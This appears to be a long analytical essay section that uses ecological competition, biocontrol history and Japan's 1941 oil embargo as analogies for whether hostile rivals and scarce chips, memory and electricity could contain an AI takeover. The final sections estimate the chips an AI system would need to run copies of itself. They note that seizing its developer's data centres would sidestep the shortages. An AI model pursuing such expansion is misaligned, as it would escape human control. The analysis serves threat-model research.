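Some of the disagreement may come from timing, because introduced plants gain new enemies over time. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010), in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges*, found that European plants introduced to North America 400 years ago had six times as many diseases as those introduced 40 years ago. Schulte, Wahl and Staude (2025), in *Non‐Native Plants Attain Native Levels of Microherbivory Richness*, found that introduced woody plants in Europe had as many species of small plant-feeding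 insects, mites and fungi as native ones after about 180 years, and other introduced plants did after about 306. Xirocostas and colleagues found no link between time since introduction and leaf damage, but their 16 species are too few to rule one out.

Even a full set of new enemies may not stop an invading plant. Schulte and colleagues found that the species feeding on well-established introduced plants could feed on about twice as many kinds of plant as the species feeding on native plants. Dickie, Allen and Waller argue in *When the novelty wears off* (2025) that enemies shared with native plants can help a fast-growing invader by harming the natives more.

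In the Lotka–Volterra model, suppose the same predators eat two kinds of prey and catch them equally easily, and one kind grows at a rate of 1 and the other at 0.5. The faster kind can support 100 predators, but the slower kind can withstand only 50. With 100 predators around, the slower kind loses animals twice as fast as it replaces them, and eventually disappears. This can happen even if the two kinds don't compete for food. So an enemy that eats every kind of prey may remove the fastest-growing kind's rivals, whereas one that specialises in the fastest-growing kind holds it back.

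### The cactus and the moth

The prickly pear, an American cactus, is the clearest example of how much the right natural enemy can limit a species. Settlers in Australia planted one species, *Opuntia stricta*, as a hedge from 1839, and used prickly pear as fodder in droughts. Prickly pears covered 4 million hectares of Queensland by 1900, and by 1925 they had overrun about 24 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales, roughly the area of the United Kingdom, with up to 16,000 plants per hectare. Slashing and burning didn't stop them. Poison worked, but it was dangerous and expensive. According to the Queensland Department of Primary Industries' *prickly pear story*, owners abandoned enormous areas.

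Scientists searched the cactus's home countries, and other places it had invaded, for insects that ate it. They found about 150 species, brought 52 to Australia for testing and released 12. The most successful was *Cactoblastis cactorum*, an Argentine moth first released in 1926, whose caterpillars tunnel through the plant. By 1933, about 80% of the infested land in Queensland and 50–60% in New South Wales was clear, according to the National Museum of Australia's *prickly pear eradication*.

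The moth would certainly have spread more slowly without human help. More than 200 workers took part in the programme, which distributed billions of egg sticks, each with 50 to 100 eggs, and pinned many of them directly to the plants. *Cochineals*, small insects that suck the plant's sap, also helped. In 1929 the Prickly Pear Commission credited them with half of the control achieved by then.

But people had tried for decades to control the cactus without success, and the moth kept killing it after they stopped distributing eggs. When the cactus grew back in some places in the mid-1930s, they released eggs again, but far fewer than before. Both species still live in Australia, and the cactus is at a small fraction of its former density.

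The same moth did much less damage to prickly pear in South Africa. One likely reason is that baboons, rodents and other insects ate the moth there. In the equations, this raises the predator's death rate, so more prey survives.

### The rabbit and the virus

The cactus barely changed in the decade when the moth destroyed it, but rabbits evolve faster. Settlers brought wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century, and the rabbits ruined crops and pasture over a huge area. In 1950 the government released the myxoma virus, which causes little harm in its natural South American hosts but killed 99.8% of the European rabbits infected with it in the laboratory, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022). In the wild, it reduced rabbit numbers by more than 90%.

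Such a deadly virus had trouble spreading. Mosquitoes carry it on their mouthparts from the skin of a sick rabbit to other rabbits, so a rabbit stops spreading it soon after dying. The original strain killed in 10 to 12 days. Milder strains soon replaced it. They killed 60–95% of laboratory rabbits and took about 17 to 28 days, which gave mosquitoes longer to pick them up.

The virus didn't become harmless. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains, citing Robert May and Roy Anderson, that parasites can be expected to evolve towards harmlessness only if the harm they do is unrelated to how well and how long they spread. Myxoma spreads to the next rabbit only when there is plenty of virus in the skin, so strains that grew more would outcompete one that grew too feebly.

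Meanwhile the rabbits that survived passed on their resistance. By 1961 the original virus killed only 71% of rabbits from one district of Victoria. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, combined 37 such trials and found that resistance rose quickly for ten years, hardly changed for the next ten to fifteen, and rose sharply again after people introduced rabbit fleas, which also carry the virus. Rabbit numbers partly recovered as resistance rose, fell again when the fleas arrived, and then began to recover again.

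The virus also changed. Strains from the 1990s attacked the immune system so severely that bacteria spread throughout the rabbit's body, and some of them killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original virus had. Kerr and colleagues see this as an arms race in which the virus was overcoming the rabbits' resistance. Three of the first five newer viruses they tested killed every laboratory rabbit they infected. Wild rabbits would presumably have done better because, unlike laboratory rabbits, they had gone through decades of selection by the virus.

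Cooke and colleagues doubt that the rabbits and the virus adapted only in response to each other. In a strict arms race, resistance should have risen steadily, but it rose in steps, which they attribute largely to the fleas and to how much food there was for young rabbits. The two accounts disagree more about timing than about whether both species adapted. The rabbits' partial recovery shows that one parasite, however deadly at first, may not suppress its prey's numbers permanently. In the 1990s a second virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, reduced rabbit numbers again.

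### How humans escaped most of their predators

There are only about 25,000 wild lions, and they rarely eat people, even though the Lotka–Volterra equations imply that 8 billion people should feed an enormous number of lions.

Fire, spears and living in groups lowered the rate at which predators caught people. People also hunted the predators, which raised their death rate. Big cats breed too slowly to replace heavy losses, and they couldn't adapt fast enough. A person who invents a better trap can show the whole village within a day, whereas it takes several years for a leopard that is wary of traps to pass this on to a few cubs.

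Parasites were much harder to escape than predators. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. Crowding helped many diseases spread, so people became more exposed to them as they built cities. In London, deaths exceeded births for much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and the city grew only because so many people moved there.

Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics have since removed most of this limit in rich countries. Smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, no longer exists outside laboratories. But humans have escaped disease less completely than they have escaped lions. Some bacteria can divide every half hour, and many have evolved resistance to drugs that once killed them.

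States have also had something like parasites. As Mediterranean trade grew in the second and first centuries BCE, so did the number of pirates who lived off it. By 67 BCE they threatened Rome's grain supply, and Rome gave its general Pompey a large fleet and sweeping powers. He cleared the sea in about three months. The pirates had multiplied because Rome was rich, and they had no plan to limit Rome's power, but Rome could plan to get rid of them.

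### What enemies need to hold a winner down

To limit a spreading species, a predator or parasite must first be able to feed on it, and preferably on little else. In 1903 Australian officials released a cochineal insect on the wrong species of prickly pear, and the insect died out. In 1914 they released it on the species it normally ate, and it greatly reduced that species.

A predator or parasite also has to multiply fast enough to keep up with its prey, so one that limits a slowly growing species can fail to limit a sudden boom. Suppose each predator in the first example can eat at most three prey a year. Each then produces at most 0.3 young a year, and 20% of predators die, so their number grows by at most 10% a year. If there are 10,000 prey and only 50 predators, the predators eat at most 150 prey, or 1.5%, in a year when the prey would otherwise grow by 50%. The predators fall further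 behind every year until the prey run out of food. Swarming locusts escape birds in a similar way.

A predator or parasite also has to keep adapting, because its prey will adapt too. The myxoma virus could keep adapting partly because it multiplies much faster than rabbits do. Even quick evolution may be too slow against prey that can learn or plan. Such prey can also attack their enemies while there are still few of them, so the enemies have to hide, spread out or breed faster than the prey can destroy them.

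## Finite resources: a limit on the total, not on who holds it

A population that escapes its predators and parasites still has to eat. Ecologists call the largest population that the available resources can sustain the *carrying capacity*. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst described growth towards such a limit with the logistic equation, the same curve that a careless ruler's empire followed in the tax example:

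dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

*N* is the number of animals, *K* is the carrying capacity and *r* is the growth rate when food is plentiful. Suppose ten deer swim to an island that can feed 1,000, and *r* is 0.5 a year. There are about 110 deer after five years, 600 after ten, 948 after fifteen and 996 after twenty. The herd grows fastest when it has 500 deer, at a rate of 125 a year. With unlimited food, there would be about 220,000 deer after twenty years.

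The carrying capacity depends on the food supply as well as on the species. The Russian biologist G. F. Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, in small tubes with a fixed daily ration. The population of *P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units, and that of *P. caudatum* at 64. When Gause doubled the ration, they levelled off at 195 and 137, roughly twice as high.

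### The scarcest input sets the limit

Most living things need many inputs, and usually only a few of them are scarce. According to *Liebig's law of the minimum*, the input in shortest supply relative to need limits growth. The law is named after the German chemist Justus von Liebig, who published it in 1855. But van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, in *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (1999), show that the agronomist Carl Sprengel had stated the essential idea in 1828. Sprengel wrote that a plant that needs twelve substances won't grow if one is missing, and will grow poorly if one is too scarce.

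Suppose a tonne of wheat takes 20 kg of nitrogen and 4 kg of phosphorus from the soil, and a field can supply 60 kg of nitrogen and 20 kg of phosphorus. The nitrogen is enough for 3 tonnes and the phosphorus for 5, so the field yields 3. Adding phosphorus would not raise the yield, and doubling the nitrogen would raise it only to 5 tonnes, because phosphorus would then run out first.

The law works fairly well in the sea, with some exceptions. *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* (Browning and Moore, 2023) compiled experiments in which researchers added nutrients to seawater and measured how much the *phytoplankton* (drifting microscopic algae and bacteria that live on sunlight) grew. Nitrogen was the main limit in 39% of the experiments and iron in 32%. In another 9%, the phytoplankton grew more only when the researchers added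 both. In parts of the south-east Atlantic, cobalt became a limit once the phytoplankton had enough nitrogen and iron.

The phytoplankton's average growth rate was 0.20 per day with one added nutrient, 0.42 with two and 0.73 with three. Temperature may explain part of this trend, since researchers tended to add more nutrients in warmer water, but the trend persisted when Browning and Moore adjusted for temperature. An agent that finds a new supply of its scarcest input may therefore grow only a little before it runs short of something else.

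### How one species can take everything

Like a fixed supply of farmland, Liebig's law and the carrying capacity limit only the total, so one consumer may still end up with everything. Similarly, a fixed supply of chips and electricity would limit how much AI systems could do in total, but one system might still control nearly all of that supply.

Gause's best-known experiment shows how one of two species sharing a limited resource can end up with all of it. He put *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* in the same tube, again with a fixed daily ration of bacteria. Both populations grew for the first five days, reaching volumes of about 65 units for *P. aurelia* and about 25 for *P. caudatum*. A unit of *P. caudatum* eats about 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so together they were eating as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would (25 × 1.64 + 65). The ration could support almost exactly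 that many, 105 units, so no food was left over.

From then on, either species could grow only if the other shrank. Each day Gause removed a tenth of the liquid, counted the animals in it, and destroyed the sample, which freed some food for the survivors. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster (about 1.12 a day against 0.79), so it replaced its own losses and also took some of the food that *P. caudatum* had been eating. Eventually *P. caudatum* disappeared. In all of these experiments with the two species, one completely displaced the other.

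The total hardly changed while this happened. Reaching the limit made the contest harsher, because both species could grow only while there was spare food. Similarly, in the Peruvian valleys Carneiro described, conquest produced larger states only once the good land was full.

Ecologists call this outcome *competitive exclusion*. Two species that depend on a single resource in exactly the same way can't coexist indefinitely under constant conditions if either has any advantage. This principle doesn't predict which species will win. *P. aurelia* won partly because waste products from the bacteria that Gause used as food slowed *P. caudatum*. In later experiments without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* grew faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated accumulated waste better, so either could win, depending on whether speed or tolerance mattered more.

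Two species can both survive if they use different resources. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* describes another of Gause's pairings, in which *P. caudatum* survived alongside *P. bursaria*. The tubes contained both bacteria and yeast, and *P. bursaria* ate mainly the yeast.

### Why the winner may be the one that needs least

The ecologist David Tilman proposed a rule for predicting which species wins when several compete for one resource. Each species has a break-even level, the amount of the resource at which its births match its deaths. The species with the lowest level wins, because its population can keep growing until too little is left for the others.

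A common formula for how growth depends on a resource is

growth = g × R / (h + R)

*R* is the level of the resource, *g* is the species' maximum growth rate and *h* is the *half-saturation constant*, the resource level at which it grows at half that maximum. If the species loses a fraction *m* of its population per day, growth matches losses when

R = h × m / (g − m)

Suppose species A has a maximum growth rate of 1.0 a day and a half-saturation constant of 2, species B has values of 0.8 and 0.5, and both have a loss rate of 0.5 a day. A breaks even at a resource level of 2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 2, and B at 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3, or about 0.83.

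| Resource level | Growth of A | Growth of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 5.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

When the resource is plentiful, A grows faster and may become much more common than B. But as both populations grow, they use up the resource. At a level of 2, A stops growing while B still gains 0.14 a day. B's continued growth lowers the level to 0.83, where A loses 0.5 a day and replaces only 0.29, so A dies out. B wins without attacking A, even if it starts as a few cells among millions.

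Higher losses can reverse the result. If both species lost 0.75 a day, A would break even at 6 and B at 7.5, so A would win. Heavy losses keep the populations small and the resource plentiful, which favours the species that grows fastest in good conditions.

Experiments support Tilman's rule quite well, at least for small organisms living in water. A 2005 review by Miller and colleagues counted eight experimental papers in favour and five against. *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?* (2007) re-examined the same thirteen and concluded that twelve supported the rule and the other had not tested it properly. It also cited many more supporting experiments on bacteria and plankton. Well-mixed water suits the rule because every cell draws on the same supply. The rule may predict less well where an owner can keep competitors away from a resource, because a low break-even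 level doesn't help a competitor that can't reach the resource.

*Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* describes an experiment in which two algae, *Asterionella* and *Synedra*, competed for silicate, which they need for their glassy shells. The model predicted from how each grew alone that *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above it, and both predictions were correct. At 20°C their needs were too similar for the model to predict a winner, but *Synedra* won every time, whatever the starting numbers.

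### Why the sea still has many kinds of plankton

If one species can take everything in a tube, it is surprising that a single lake can contain dozens of species of phytoplankton. They all need light and much the same nutrients, and the wind keeps mixing the water they drift in. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked why the best competitor had not eliminated the rest.

Part of the answer is that several resources may be scarce at once. Suppose species A needs at least a nitrogen level of 2 and a phosphorus level of 1, while B needs at least 0.83 and 3. B wins if only nitrogen is scarce, and A wins if only phosphorus is. If both are scarce, the two can coexist, provided that each uses relatively more of the nutrient that limits its own growth. Each species then limits its own growth more than the other's, so whichever becomes rare can recover.

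This depends on a trade-off, since a species that needed the least of both nutrients would still win. Beren Millidge argued that such trade-offs are common because living things have limited energy, and a cell can't use the same energy for two abilities. That argument is stronger for a cell than for an organisation. A country can have fishermen, farmers and miners at the same time, each with different tools, and it doesn't have to become worse at fishing to mine. It still has to divide its workers and money among them, but a large enough country could lead in all three.

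Species can also create resources for one another. Some algae need vitamins that they can't make. Hutchinson pointed out that such an alga could coexist with a less efficient competitor that makes more of the vitamin than it needs, because the more efficient alga would starve without the other. *Cross-feeding yields high-dimensional chaos and coexistence of species beyond exclusion principle* (2026) models a community in which many species leak chemicals that others can eat. In this model, the number of species that can coexist depends on both how many chemicals they exchange and how many arrive from outside. A dominant agent might likewise spare weaker agents that make something it needs, but only until it learns to make that thing itself.

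Hutchinson's main explanation was that conditions change before one species can displace the others. If a species can displace another much faster than the environment changes, it will. If the two processes take about the same time, the advantage may pass to the other species before the displacement is complete. Suppose one alga gains 10% a week on another in cold water, and the other gains 10% a week on it in warm water. After 26 cold weeks the first has gained about twelvefold, and after 26 warm weeks the two are back where they started. If each season lasted ten years, the alga at a disadvantage would be gone long before the season changed.

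But this balance is fragile. With 27 cold weeks and 25 warm ones, the cold-water alga would gain 21% a year, which compounds to more than ten-thousandfold in fifty years. *Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* distinguishes *equalizing* mechanisms, which slow extinction by making competitors more nearly equal, from *stabilizing* mechanisms, which help a species recover when it becomes rare. In this example, alternating seasons only equalize. Lasting coexistence needs a stabilizing mechanism, such as species being limited by different resources or predators that concentrate on whichever species is common.

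Hutchinson saw a related difficulty, which was that if competition among the plankton never finished, chance should often eliminate species. Yet fossils in the mud of Linsley Pond in Connecticut showed that several kinds of *diatom* (algae with glassy shells) had lived there together for very long periods. He thought some lake species might be restocked from the bottom near the shore, but this could hardly explain how species persist in the open ocean.

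Changing conditions can stabilize a community if they alter how strongly the species compete. In *The effect of environmental variation on stable coexistence of competitors*, Einum, Burton and colleagues (2026) put two species of water flea, *Daphnia magna* and *Daphnia pulex*, together in 46 jars. They kept some jars at 17°C and moved others every week between 14 and 20°C or between 10 and 24°C. At a constant temperature, *D. pulex* greatly outnumbered *D. magna*, and each *D. magna* slowed the growth of *D. pulex* about twice as much as another *D. pulex* did. With the largest swings, *D. pulex* slowed its own growth more than *D. magna* slowed it, and *D. pulex* outnumbered *D. magna* by less.

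Einum and colleagues then estimated how likely the two species were to coexist in the long run, given the uncertainty in their measurements. The conditions for coexistence held in 91% of their estimates at a constant temperature, 97% with small temperature swings and 99.9% with large ones. So the swings made coexistence more likely, but it was already likely without them. The experiment lasted only about two months and used one genetic strain of each species.

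Perhaps phytoplankton compete less than Hutchinson thought. In *Phytoplankton biodiversity and the inverted paradox* (2021), Behrenfeld, O'Malley and colleagues point out that the cells are usually so far apart that the patches of depleted water around them rarely overlap. They calculate that if no species had an advantage, chance would take at least 100,000 years to start eliminating many of them, even in a patch of sea a kilometre wide and a metre deep. On this view, the puzzle is why phytoplankton have only tens of thousands of species when land plants have hundreds of thousands. They answer that small grazers eat phytoplankton about as fast as the average cell divides, so species that divide more slowly than average decline until only species that divide at nearly the same rate remain.

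Under Tilman's rule, species compete through the overall level of a nutrient, which even distant cells can lower together, so the spacing of the cells doesn't settle the matter. But if Behrenfeld and colleagues are right, the variety of plankton is weaker evidence against a takeover than Millidge suggested. The species that share the sea would be those that happened to be closely matched, and we would learn little from their coexistence about what happens when one competitor is much better than the others.

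### Lifting the limit

A limit on the total can also change. The largest example began when *cyanobacteria*, a group of bacteria that live on sunlight, evolved a new kind of photosynthesis. Earlier microbes had used light, but they also needed electrons from substances such as hydrogen, hydrogen sulphide or dissolved iron, which were plentiful only in some places. Cyanobacteria could take electrons from water, so in Liebig's terms they replaced a scarce input with an abundant one.

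Their waste product was oxygen, which began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago. It was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive, whose descendants now survive mainly in places without oxygen, such as deep mud and animals' guts. Other organisms evolved to use it, which let them get roughly fifteen times as much energy from the same amount of sugar. Oxygen also turned most of the iron dissolved in the sea into rust, which sank. As a result, iron is now so scarce in much of the ocean that it limits the growth of phytoplankton, including cyanobacteria.

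The cyanobacteria changed the Earth for all other life without taking it over or fighting other organisms. An agent that escapes a shared limit can also harm others without taking their resources, because its waste may ruin the conditions they depend on.

People deliberately lifted a limit when they learned to make nitrogen fertiliser. Air is mostly nitrogen, but crops can't use it in that form. Nineteenth-century farmers relied on manure, nitrogen-rich deposits shipped from South America, and beans and clover, whose roots house bacteria that convert nitrogen into a form crops can use. Fields needed more nitrogen, though experts disagreed about this at the time. *Use and Misuse of Nitrogen in Agriculture* (van der Ploeg, Schweigert and Bachmann, 2001) reports that Sprengel recommended mineral nitrogen fertiliser, while Liebig vehemently denied around 1850 that fields needed it.

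In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists found a way to use the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber did so in 1909 by combining it with hydrogen to make ammonia. Carl Bosch scaled up the method, and the first large factory opened in Germany in 1913. By common estimates, nearly half of the people now alive depend on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer. The world had about 1.6 billion people in 1900 and has more than 8 billion today, so any estimate of carrying capacity based on the farming of 1900 would have been far too low.

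The limit moved but didn't disappear, because ammonia factories need a lot of energy and hydrogen, which they get mostly from natural gas, and crops still need phosphorus and water. A species in Verhulst's equation can't change *K*, but people who notice a shortage can look for a substitute. Finite resources are therefore a less dependable limit on agents that do research than on animals such as deer.

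### Japan's oil in 1941

A rival that controls the supply of a resource can limit an agent's share of it. In 1941 the world was not short of oil, and the United States produced more than half of it. But Japan had very little of its own and bought about four-fifths of what it used from the United States.

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. In July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina, where they could threaten the British and Dutch colonies in South-East Asia. The United States froze Japan's assets and by August had stopped selling it oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also imposed restrictions. Japan had enough oil in storage for perhaps two years, or less if it fought a major war.

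Under the embargo, every month that Japan's leaders waited, the navy burned oil it couldn't replace, so a war that looked risky in December would look worse the following summer. They could have ended the embargo by giving up most of what they had conquered, but they were unwilling to. They decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and on 7 December they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering.

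The embargo made delay much more damaging for Japan, but it wasn't the only cause of the war. Japan was already expanding, and some of its leaders had wanted the Dutch oil for years. Cutting off an input works best against an agent that can neither replace it nor take it from someone else. In the First World War, the British navy cut off the Chilean nitrate that Germany needed for explosives and fertiliser, but German factories replaced it by making ammonia with nitrogen from the air. Japan tried to make oil from coal but never produced nearly enough, while the Dutch oilfields were within reach and poorly defended.

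Japan captured the oilfields in early 1942, but it still had to ship the oil home across thousands of kilometres of sea. American submarines and aircraft sank its tankers faster than it could build them, and by the spring of 1945 almost no oil was getting through.

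## Whether hostile rivals and scarce computing power would contain AI systems

Japan's expansion in 1941 depended on oil that other countries controlled. An AI system that tried to expand in late 2026 would similarly depend on memory chips, processors and electricity. It could copy its weights in minutes, but each copy would need a computer to run on.

An AI system's weights have to be in fast memory while it runs. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, so one copy fills 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300, an advanced AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so each copy needs four B300s. A system with 1,000 of these chips could run 250 copies. If it planned to run 10,000 copies, it would need another 39,000 chips.

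### What an expanding AI system would need

The estimates below for memory plants come from *AI Has a Memory Problem*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and those for processors come from TechInsights' industry newsletter, *The Chip Insider*. The estimate for electricity, from Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), assumes that AI can already do all the work people do.

| Input | Who controls most of it | How fast supply can grow |
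|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron | A new plant costs $15–20 billion and takes several years |
| AI processors | Nvidia and a few other designers, and TSMC, which makes most of the chips | Three years to design a chip, and five to take a factory from concept to volume production |
| Electricity | Power companies, and the governments that license them | About four years for the first doubling |
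| Money | Investors and customers | Quickly, for as long as they are willing |

By Liebig's law, the scarcest input sets the limit, and in late 2026 that is probably memory. If the supply of memory grew, another input would soon become the limit. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* lists other products that AI companies increasingly demand, including the most advanced processors, the packaging that joins them to memory, and the machines that print the finest circuits.

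### The memory shortage

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, the main kind of working memory. CSIS expects data centres to take about 70% of all memory output in 2026. SK Hynix has warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

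These forecasts come from companies that sell memory, and customers who expect years of shortage are more likely to sign long contracts. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' worry that record spending on data centres would end in oversupply, as earlier memory booms did. But manufacturers can't expand quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix are investing more, and *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) attributes the delay in expanding partly to increasingly complicated manufacturing steps.

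Offering more money therefore secures fewer extra chips than one might expect. Factories can make only a limited number this year, so a customer who offers more mostly takes chips from another customer and adds to the supplier's profit. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of about 80%.

Much of the future supply is also already under contract. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reports that Samsung is moving 60–70% of its memory capacity into binding multi-year contracts. If large customers have reserved 65 of every 100 chips, a newcomer can buy at most 35, however much money it has.

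Contracts that reserve computing power favour whoever already holds the supply, but they also protect large customers from one another, because none of them can buy what the others have reserved. The shortage therefore tends to preserve the existing division of computing power. It would keep out an AI system that started with no resources and tried to gain power by renting computing capacity, but it would do much less to stop one that gained control of its own developer's data centres, since the developer has already bought the chips.

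### Denying chips to a rival

Governments can change who gets the scarce chips. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's *GPU cluster performance* in May 2025, and China had 15%. GPU cluster performance is a measure of the computing power of the groups of chips that train and run AI. Several competing companies share the American portion, so no single AI system has close to 75% of the total.

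The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, as a way to close that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned users from this requirement.

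The rule seems to have immediately affected Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models. According to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, the company dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia the week the government announced the rule. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

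Despite the controls, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports to China that Taiwan records, because many servers travel through other countries. These figures include ordinary, unrestricted servers, but the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000–450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. This is good evidence of a large trade in AI chips, but the 1.5-gigawatt estimate rests on the analysts' own data.

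Some of these chips may have reached Moonshot. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes a Bloomberg report that the company agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips in China. Moonshot disputes the documents. By November, a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Buyers wouldn't pay that much if the chips were easy to get, so the controls make computing power scarcer in China without cutting it off.

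Chip controls are an odd check on a takeover because they restrain the country in second place. The US government, which controls the chip supply, would not embargo an American AI system that pulled ahead of all others, and its embargo on other countries would have weakened some of the rivals that might have combined against that system.

### How fast AI could expand the supply

The shortages would matter much less if AI systems could build factories. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that they could once AI can do the cognitive work that people do, because such a system could also control robots. The supply of workers has always limited physical production, since a country can build more machine tools but can't manufacture people to run them. Robots would remove that limit. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces a person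 who earns $30 an hour. The robot would then pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Binder used *input-output tables* to work out how fast a robot economy could grow. In these tables, the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Making aluminium, for example, takes electricity, ore and machinery, and making the machinery takes steel. From this one can calculate the fastest rate at which the industries could together copy themselves if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. With the production methods of 2017, output would double about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time to somewhat under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

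Raw materials don't stop this growth in Binder's calculation. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become several times more expensive without slowing the rest much. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels might take about two years to double instead of one. Even if robots couldn't do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people.

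But the growth would start slowly, because hardly any of the robots exist yet. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time, and electricity to double in four years and then again in two. Binder writes that a two-year head start means four times the production, which is true once output doubles every year. During the first four-year doubling, the same head start gives only 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, times as much electricity.

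The calculation also applies more to an economy that has finished automating than to a single AI system trying to get there. Binder accepts that current systems aren't close to doing all human work. An industry that takes longer than the others to expand could also hold them all back. Robots need chips, and if a chip factory still takes five years to build, the tenth robot factory may have no chips for its robots. Binder finds that chips could cost ten times as much without slowing growth significantly, but this doesn't show that a long wait for chips would have as little effect. AI might shorten the three years of design much more than the years of pouring concrete and testing machines.

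An AI system could avoid some of the wait for more computing power by using what it has more efficiently. If better software halved the memory each copy needs, the system could immediately run twice as many copies on the same chips. Under Tilman's rule, the species that can survive on the lowest level of a scarce resource displaces its competitors. But an AI system can't use someone else's data centre just because it needs less computing power.

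### Whether one country could outgrow the others

Faster growth for everyone wouldn't by itself give anyone a larger share. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how it might. If AI turns output into additional workers, who produce more output, growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

*Y₀* is the economy's starting size, *t* is time in years, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose *k* is 0.05, the leader's starting size is 1, and its rival's is 0.5. The leader initially grows at 5% a year and the rival at 2.5%.

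| Year | Leader | Rival | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 15 | 4 | 0.80 | 83% |
| 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 95% |

Under the equation, the leader's economy becomes infinite in year 20, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth before then. Whether the leader takes nearly everything depends on how much faster than its rivals it has grown by the time it reaches that limit.

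The leader would also need to start with more than half of the world's output. The United States has about a quarter, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States and its allies together have more than half, and a large lead in AI might raise the United States' own share above half.

No country can make everything it needs, and chips are the clearest example. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Forethought thinks a leading country might still give up trade. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep the same share of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

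Forethought finds it much harder to answer the objection that followers can copy the leader. Rivals can avoid repeating the leader's research by taking its products apart, hiring its engineers or spying on it. Trade would spread the technology even further. For example, an American AI system with abundant ideas but few factories might instruct workers in German factories to build robots, which would leave the robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it.

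A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagrees about the copying, arguing that once AI systems do all the research, no human engineers will know the secrets, so rivals will have nobody to bribe or hire. The commenter thinks that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. The point about spies is reasonable, but a competitor could still buy a robot and dismantle it. A small country would also need to import nearly every input in the table, so it is a very large assumption that nobody would impose such an embargo.

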